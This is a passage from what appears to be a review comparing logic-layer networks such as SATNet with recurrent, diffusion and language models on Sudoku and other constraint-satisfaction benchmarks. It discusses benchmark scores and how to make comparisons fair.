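The fourth column shows whether each system finds an exact solution to the problem it has learned, which may still differ from the true problem.

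| Method | What it learns | Solver in training | Exact at inference | Largest problem shown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SATNet | Weights for a relaxed MAXSAT problem | Yes, relaxed | No | 9 by 9 Sudoku |
| OptNet | Linear equations | Yes | Yes, but allows fractions | 4 by 4 Sudoku |
| First-order layer | Linear equations | Yes, two calls per step | Nearly, but allows fractions | 9 by 9 Sudoku, training loss only |
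| ODYN | Linear equations | Yes | Yes, but allows fractions | 4 by 4 Sudoku |
| Black-box gradients | Costs, with constraints given | Yes, two calls per step | Yes | 30-by-30 maps and 40-city tours |
| Constraint mining | Linear constraints on whole numbers | No | Yes | 9 by 9 Sudoku |
| E-PLL | Costs for pairs of values | Only to fill in missing labels | Yes for puzzles, no for large proteins | Proteins with hundreds of amino acids |
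| Li, Huang and colleagues | Limits on the number of true variables | Yes | Yes | 9 by 9 visual Sudoku |
| Graph Reasoning Networks | SATNet weights for classifying graphs | Yes, relaxed | No | Graphs with 20 nodes |

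## Comparison with neural networks that have no logic module

The SATNet paper argued in 2019 that deep networks struggle with strict rules that span a whole problem. As evidence, it reported that the better of two convolutional networks solved 15.1% of new Sudoku boards. Networks with no logic module have since solved more than 99% of much harder boards, at least when the clues are symbols instead of images. Some of these networks have only a few million weights, so size doesn't explain the improvement. They apply the same weights to the whole board repeatedly instead of producing an answer in one pass.

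### Cells that exchange messages

In 2018, before SATNet appeared, Palm, Paquet and Winther introduced recurrent relational networks, which have no logic module. For Sudoku, the network connects each cell to the 20 others in its row, column and box. At every step, each cell receives a message from each of these neighbors and updates a list of numbers that describes its current state. The same functions compute the messages and updates for every cell and every step. The network solved 96.6% of 17-clue test puzzles.

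This result shows that a neural network can learn to solve Sudoku, but it isn't a fair comparison with SATNet. The connections between cells supplied information that SATNet had to learn. The training set was also 20 times larger, with 180,000 puzzles to SATNet's 9,000.

*Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) uses the same 180,000 puzzles to examine why repetition helps. It grades each puzzle by how many rounds a simple solver needs if it fills in every cell that the current board determines in each round. The paper's standard network settles gradually into an answer and takes longer on puzzles that need more rounds (correlation 0.85), as we would expect if it made its deductions one after another. A recursive version with a tenth as many weights was more accurate at every level of difficulty.

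The recurrent transformer of Yang, Ishay and Lee (2023) dropped the fixed connections between cells. It computes how much each cell should draw on every other cell, so it has to learn during training that rows, columns and boxes matter. It can also take images as input, and the researchers tested it on both textual and visual Sudoku. They report clear advantages over SATNet and describe their network as solving the symbol grounding problem. If so, a network can learn to read digits and learn the rules together without a logic layer.

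### How a tiny recursive model works

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which Guan Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, needed much less data. It has 27 million weights in two modules, one of which updates several times for every update of the other. The researchers released Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very hard puzzles with a standard training set of 1,000. HRM solved 55.0% of the test puzzles.

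Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, replaced the two modules with a single two-layer network, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). The version for Sudoku has about 5 million weights and solved 87.4%. It stores two lists of numbers for every cell, an answer state y and a working state z, and proceeds as follows:

1. Convert the clues into a third list, x.
2. Add x, y and z, and pass the sum through the network to get a new z. Do this six times.
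3. Add y and z, and pass the sum through the same network to get a new y.
4. Carry out steps 2 and 3 three times in total. This uses the network 21 times, and y then gives a complete board.
5. Start another round from the current y and z, for up to 16 rounds.

Training compares the board with the correct solution after every round, but sends gradients back through only the last seven uses of the network. This limits the computing resources that training needs, even though a full run uses the network 336 times. The network also learns to predict whether its current board is entirely correct.

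Suppose you can deduce that a cell is a 3 only after finding that a neighboring cell is a 7. TRM can fill in the 7 in one round and the 3 in a later one, while a one-pass network has to fill in both at once. TRM can also correct its mistakes, because no entry is final until the last round.

### Recurrence and size

Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, compared HRM with four networks of roughly the same size, trained on the same puzzles. On 500 test puzzles, HRM and two transformers that repeatedly revised the board steadily reduced their errors over 16 steps. An ordinary transformer that made one pass and a GRU, a recurrent network that reads the cells in sequence without revising its answer, each had more than 30 wrong cells per board. One of the transformers that revised the board solved slightly more puzzles than HRM, so HRM's two-level design doesn't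 seem to explain its success.

*Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (Sghaier, Parviz and Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2026) reports another comparison, on a collection of logic puzzles called Pencil Puzzle Bench. A one-pass transformer with 27 million weights solved none of the collection's Sudokus, while a TRM with 7 million weights, which revises its answer repeatedly, solved 46.7% after training on the same data. At this scale, repeated revision clearly matters more than size, though these experiments don't show that size never matters. The claim from 2019 still holds reasonably well for one-pass networks with small training sets.

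Rodrigues and Kang also looked for the rules inside HRM. A simple classifier could predict from HRM's internal state whether a cell broke a row, column or box rule, with about 88% accuracy. However, removing the directions in the state that the classifier relied on changed HRM's answers no more than removing random directions. The researchers therefore found no compact part of the state that HRM uses to apply the rules. SATNet has an advantage here, at least on small problems, because Li and colleagues could decode its weights into constraints for an exact solver.

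### Scores on Sudoku-Extreme

The standard test set has 422,786 puzzles. The table gives the share solved by systems that trained on the 1,000 standard puzzles.

| System | Puzzles solved (%) | Method at test time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HRM | 55.0 | 16 rounds |
| TRM | 87.4 | 16 rounds |
| Simpler TRM | 91.2 | 16 rounds |
| Simpler TRM, run for longer | 96.7 | 64 rounds |
| Probabilistic TRM | 98.75 | Many runs with random noise |
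| Multiplier network | 99.99 | Search with explicit rules |

The third and fourth rows come from *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026), which merges TRM's two states into one. Some numbers in the merged state change quickly, and others average the network's outputs over many steps. The network reads its answer only from the averages. Without the averaging, the score fell from 91.2% to 55.0%, while accuracy on the training puzzles rose to 99.3%.

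Running longer can help TRM too. Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, ran two trained TRMs on 1,000 especially hard test puzzles for 512 rounds instead of 16. The share of puzzles solved at some point rose from 59.2% to 87.5% for one version and from 74.4% to 91.9% for the other. More than two-thirds of each version's apparent failures were therefore unfinished computations. Once the first version found a solution, it kept it on 859 of the 875 puzzles it solved. The puzzles it never solved were not rated harder than the rest.

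Some TRM runs get stuck on a wrong board. Sghaier and colleagues addressed this by running many copies of a trained TRM in parallel and adding different random numbers to each copy's state in every round. The system returns the board with the highest probability of being correct, as estimated by the network. On one puzzle that TRM normally failed, 8 of 100 noisy runs found the solution. Selecting a run this way works well because the network's estimates are good. On a validation set, accuracy was at most 1.4 percentage points lower than with perfect selection.

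*Diffusion as a Training Curriculum for Timestep-Free Iterative Reasoning* (Drozdova, Sirbu and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that combines long runs with noise and needs only one run per puzzle. At every step, the network replaces its guesses for the blank cells with fresh random noise and carries information forward in a separate hidden state. It solved 99.90% of Sudoku-Extreme in up to 10,000 steps. With the same noise at every step, it solved only about 38%. The network has no logic module, but each cell can use information only from cells in its own row, column or box, so part of the structure of Sudoku is built in.

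The last row of the table, a useful check on all these results, comes from *The Lagrangian Brain* (He and Wu, 2026), which is mainly a theory of how brains work. Its system learns the rules by counting. An allowed combination, such as a 3 in one cell and a 7 in another, appears in about 12 of every 1,000 solved boards, so a combination that never appears is almost certainly forbidden. From the 1,000 training solutions, He and Wu recovered exactly 7,290 forbidden combinations, one for each of the nine digits in each of the 810 pairs of cells that share a row, column or box.

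The system solves a puzzle by changing one cell at a time. Each rule has a penalty that grows for as long as the board breaks that rule, which eventually forces one of the cells to change. The system solved all but 27 of the 422,786 puzzles within its time limit, and solved those 27 when it ran for longer. In a sample of 1,000 puzzles, the median time was about a tenth of a second on one processor core. With the same rules but without the growing penalties, the system solved none.

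This is an explicit rule learner with a search procedure, not an ordinary neural network. It shows that the rules of Sudoku are easy to extract from 1,000 solved boards, so Sudoku-Extreme is hard mostly because of the search. High scores by recurrent networks on this benchmark are therefore better evidence of an ability to search than of unusual skill at discovering rules.

### Masked diffusion

A masked diffusion model learns to predict hidden cells of a completed board. To solve a puzzle, it normally fills in a few cells at a time and never changes them afterward, so one early mistake can ruin the board.

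Zhou, Wu and Zanette (2026), in *Random Remasking Scales Masked Diffusion Inference*, removed this restriction. Their method predicts the whole board, hides a random selection of cells and predicts again. When the prediction stops changing, it hides fewer cells and continues. On puzzles the researchers call Sudoku-Hard, the method raised the score of an ordinary masked diffusion model from 48.7% to 93.5% without retraining. Also training the model on its own mistakes raised the score to 97.5%.

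Extra computation helped much more when the researchers hid cells at random than when they hid the cells about which the model was least confident. With random hiding, 16 times as much computation raised the score from 65.8% to 97.5%. The same increase raised it only from 68.7% to 69.6% when the least confident cells were hidden. This is probably because hiding only those cells leaves in place any mistakes the model is confident about.

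The 97.5% result from Zhou and colleagues doesn't belong in the table above because they trained on about 2.3 million puzzles and tested on 1,000, and solving one puzzle took 49.4 seconds on a modern graphics chip.

### Language models

Large language models did very badly on Sudoku-Extreme in 2025. *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (Baek, Jo and colleagues, 2026) lists several scores of 0%, including one for DeepSeek-R1, but presents them as a guide to the puzzles' difficulty rather than as a controlled comparison.

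Language models from early 2026 did better on a different test, Pencil Puzzle Bench. Sghaier and colleagues compared their system, the noisy TRM, with seven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on five types of puzzle. The best single model, answering from one prompt, solved 34.7% of the puzzles, and 55.1% were solved by at least one of the seven. The noisy TRM averaged 91.2%. The percentages imply that the test had only 49 puzzles, of which the best language model solved 17. The TRM had also trained on these types of puzzle, while nobody outside the companies knows whether the language models had.

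Newer models have overtaken all seven, so these scores are weak evidence of what current language models can do. Scores also depend heavily on the test conditions, because any model that can write and run a short program can solve Sudoku with a conventional search.

Repeated revision can also work inside a language model. *Not Too Hard, Not Too Easy* (2026) trains small Qwen3 models to repair a board over and over. In one example from Sudoku-Extreme, a model with 1.7 billion weights first reached the correct solution on its 34th attempt. In another, a model with 8 billion weights reached the correct solution by the eighth attempt and still had it after 128.

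### What a fair comparison has to control

SATNet solved 98.3% of its test boards, and the noisy TRM solved 98.75% of Sudoku-Extreme, but the two tests are very different. SATNet's boards have 31 to 42 clues, while people collected the Sudoku-Extreme puzzles because they are hard. The comparisons by Glass and colleagues and by He and Wu don't include SATNet, so they don't show how it would do on Sudoku-Extreme. The nearest evidence is SATNet's score of about 86% on boards with 17 clues.

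The number of clues is only a rough guide to a puzzle's difficulty. Many 17-clue puzzles need no guessing. Dillon (2026), in *Speed is Confidence*, describes Sudoku-Extreme as a set of 17-clue puzzles, but an example from it in *Less is More* has 25 clues. A better measure is the number of guesses a conventional solver needs. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) uses this measure and identifies puzzles in which a list of standard logical techniques leaves almost every blank cell unsolved.

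Two different datasets go by the name Sudoku-Hard. The Sudoku-Hard puzzles that Zhou and colleagues used are Sudoku-Extreme puzzles that needed more than ten guesses. *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* uses the name "Sudoku-hard" for the 2018 dataset of Palm and colleagues.

Glass and colleagues retrained three other recurrent networks on the standard 1,000 puzzles, giving each as much training as their own system. The table compares the results with the published scores.

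| Network | Published score (%) | Conditions of the published test | Score after retraining (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FPRM | 94.2 | 1,000 puzzles, with about 100 times as much computation per test puzzle | 71.1 |
| SFPRM | 96.6 | 5,000 puzzles | 73.6 |
| RSM | 97.5 | 3.8 million puzzles, with extra steps at test time | 20.5 |

The retrained networks used settings their creators had chosen for other conditions, so careful tuning might have raised the scores in the last column. The differences are still large enough to show that a published percentage means little unless the training set size and amount of computation are reported with it.

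Augmentation expands the 1,000 standard puzzles to about a million by adding 1,000 altered copies of each. These copies use the symmetries of Sudoku described earlier. To produce them, a person has to know which rows can be swapped without making a legal board illegal, and this depends on where the boxes are. SymSATNet used the symmetries to reduce SATNet's weights from 618,000 to 18, which shows how much information the symmetries contain. The original SATNet trained on its 9,000 boards without altered copies.

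An error in augmentation can also greatly reduce accuracy. For a maze benchmark, TRM's code rotated and reflected each map together with its shortest path. Many maps have several equally short paths, and the benchmark used a rule to choose one, but the altered labels no longer followed that rule. Glass and colleagues found that TRM solved 84.6% of mazes without augmentation but only 11.7% with it. After they corrected the labels, it solved 94.5%.

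These systems differ in how much information about the board's structure they start with. SATNet received the board as a flat list of bits, with no information about which cells were neighbors. Recurrent relational networks and the network of Drozdova and colleagues start with the correct connections between cells. TRM falls in between, because its Sudoku version has to learn how the 81 positions relate to each other, but the altered copies of its training puzzles provide many hints.

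Sudoku-Extreme gives the clues as symbols, so scores on it aren't comparable with SATNet's 63.2% on visual Sudoku. If the clues were images, reading errors would lower the scores. A classifier with 99.2% accuracy would read all 25 clues in a puzzle correctly only 82% of the time.

Glass and colleagues trained TRM twice with different random seeds. Both runs peaked above 88%, but by the end of training one had fallen to 84.6% and the other to 70.0%. The peak scores are slightly inflated because the researchers used part of the test set to find the peaks.

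A direct test would train SATNet and TRM on the same 9,000 boards, with the same augmentation or none, and test both on easy and hard puzzles over several seeds. Scrambling the boards, as Wang and colleagues did, would also remove any advantage from a known layout.

### Changing the difficulty of the rules

Sudoku always has the same rules, so experiments on it can't show how the value of logic depends on the rules. *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* (Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt, 2026) introduces NeSySy, a generator that creates new rules and data that obey them. In the main version, the rules are random clauses about true/false outputs. A neural network turns random inputs into outputs, and a MAXSAT solver then changes as few outputs as possible to satisfy the clauses.

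The number of clauses per variable controls the difficulty. The rules rarely matter when there are few clauses, and when there are many, so few legal outputs remain that predicting them is almost trivial. An ordinary network did worst at about two clauses per variable.

The researchers compared this network with three ways of improving it:

- **CCN+**, the constraint layer described earlier, adjusts the network's scores during training and at inference.
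- **Exact repair** uses a MAXSAT solver at inference to find the legal output that differs from the network's prediction in the fewest places.
- **A sequential model** receives no rules. It predicts the outputs one at a time, taking into account the ones it has already predicted.

The table shows the change in accuracy from the ordinary network, in percentage points, and how often the two methods without a guarantee broke the rules.

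| Clauses per variable | CCN+ | Exact repair | Sequential model | Violations, ordinary network (%) | Violations, sequential model (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | +1.0 | +3.9 | +7.5 | 10.5 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 0.0 | +2.9 | +6.2 | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| 4 | −1.6 | +1.6 | +3.1 | 4.0 | 0.0 |

The sequential model was the most accurate in every row, although it had to learn the rules from examples. The ordinary network predicts each output separately. If two outputs have to differ and the network is unsure about both, it may well give them the same value. The sequential model can choose the first output and then pick a different value for the second.

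Exact repair guarantees a legal output but often has little basis for choosing among the legal ones. The researchers give an example with a three-digit binary output in which the rules forbid only 100 and 010. If the network predicts 100, changing any one digit makes the output legal, so 000, 110 and 101 are equally close. A repair method that used the network's probabilities could choose among them. Mulamba and colleagues found that probabilities made a large difference in visual Sudoku, so the results for exact repair may understate what a solver can contribute.

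With only 80 training examples, when we might expect explicit rules to help most, the sequential model gained 8.4 points and exact repair gained 5.3, though the uncertainty is large enough that this order could be due to chance. With 16,000 examples, the gains fell to 3.9 and 1.7 points, and CCN+ was 1.3 points worse than the ordinary network.

The researchers also tested real-valued outputs with rules that limit their ranges. Exact repair reduced the average error by 3% to 5%. A differentiable correction layer increased the error by 38% at two clauses per variable, and preparing the layer took too long when there were more clauses. In these tests, finding the closest legal output worked better than adjusting one value at a time.

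A different experiment compared DeepProbLog with an ordinary neural network of the same design. The training labels recorded only whether the outputs satisfied a formula, not what the individual outputs were. DeepProbLog predicted the outputs and computed the probability of the formula from them, while the ordinary network predicted the label directly.

DeepProbLog and the ordinary network performed about equally when the formula had very few or very many clauses, and DeepProbLog did better in between. Its advantage was greatest with small networks and mostly disappeared with deeper ones. Making the relation between inputs and hidden outputs more complex hurt the ordinary network's performance but hardly changed DeepProbLog's.

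These results suggest that a flexible network can often learn the rules for itself when every output has a label, and that supplied rules are more valuable when labels are missing. However, DeepProbLog was the only system of its kind in the test, and the tasks were artificial. The sequential model is also not guaranteed to satisfy the rules. Buleshnyi and colleagues recommend combining it with exact repair, which would correct the remaining violations.

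### A recurrent network that guides a solver

*G-RRM* (Bertram, Bhavnani and colleagues, 2026) combines a recurrent network with a conventional solver while keeping the solver's guarantee. The network resembles HRM and TRM but treats all digits alike, so relabelling the digits in a puzzle relabels its answer in the same way. On its own, the network solved 91.1% of 9 by 9 boards. The combined system uses the network's predictions only to decide what the solver should try first.

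The simplest version uses backtracking, which fills in one cell at a time and goes back when a cell has no legal digit left:

1. The network scores every digit in every cell.
2. The solver chooses the blank cell with the fewest legal digits.
3. It tries those digits in order of their scores, starting with the highest.
4. If it reaches a dead end, it goes back and tries the next digit.

With a SAT solver, the network's board instead determines whether the solver first tries true or false for each variable. Neither version rules out any possibility, so the solver still finds the correct board when the network is wrong.

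Guidance from the network made backtracking 33.3 times as fast on the median puzzle, and the median number of dead ends fell from 2,865 to zero. Glucose, a modern SAT solver, became 1.70 times as fast. CaDiCaL, another modern solver, showed no significant gain on the median puzzle and was slightly slower on average. CaDiCaL spends most of its time on fixed overhead instead of search. Unlike Glucose, which can abandon the network's suggestions, it keeps returning to them after a restart, even when they are bad.

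The large gain for backtracking is less impressive because the backtracking solver was a simple Python program. Conventional SAT solvers already solve puzzles of this size in milliseconds. On 25 by 25 boards, which should leave more room for improvement, Glucose became only 1.17 times as fast, even when every suggestion was correct.

Guidance also helped on the hardest searches, where the network was more likely to be wrong. At the 99th percentile, the number of dead ends in backtracking fell from about 42,000 to about 18,000.
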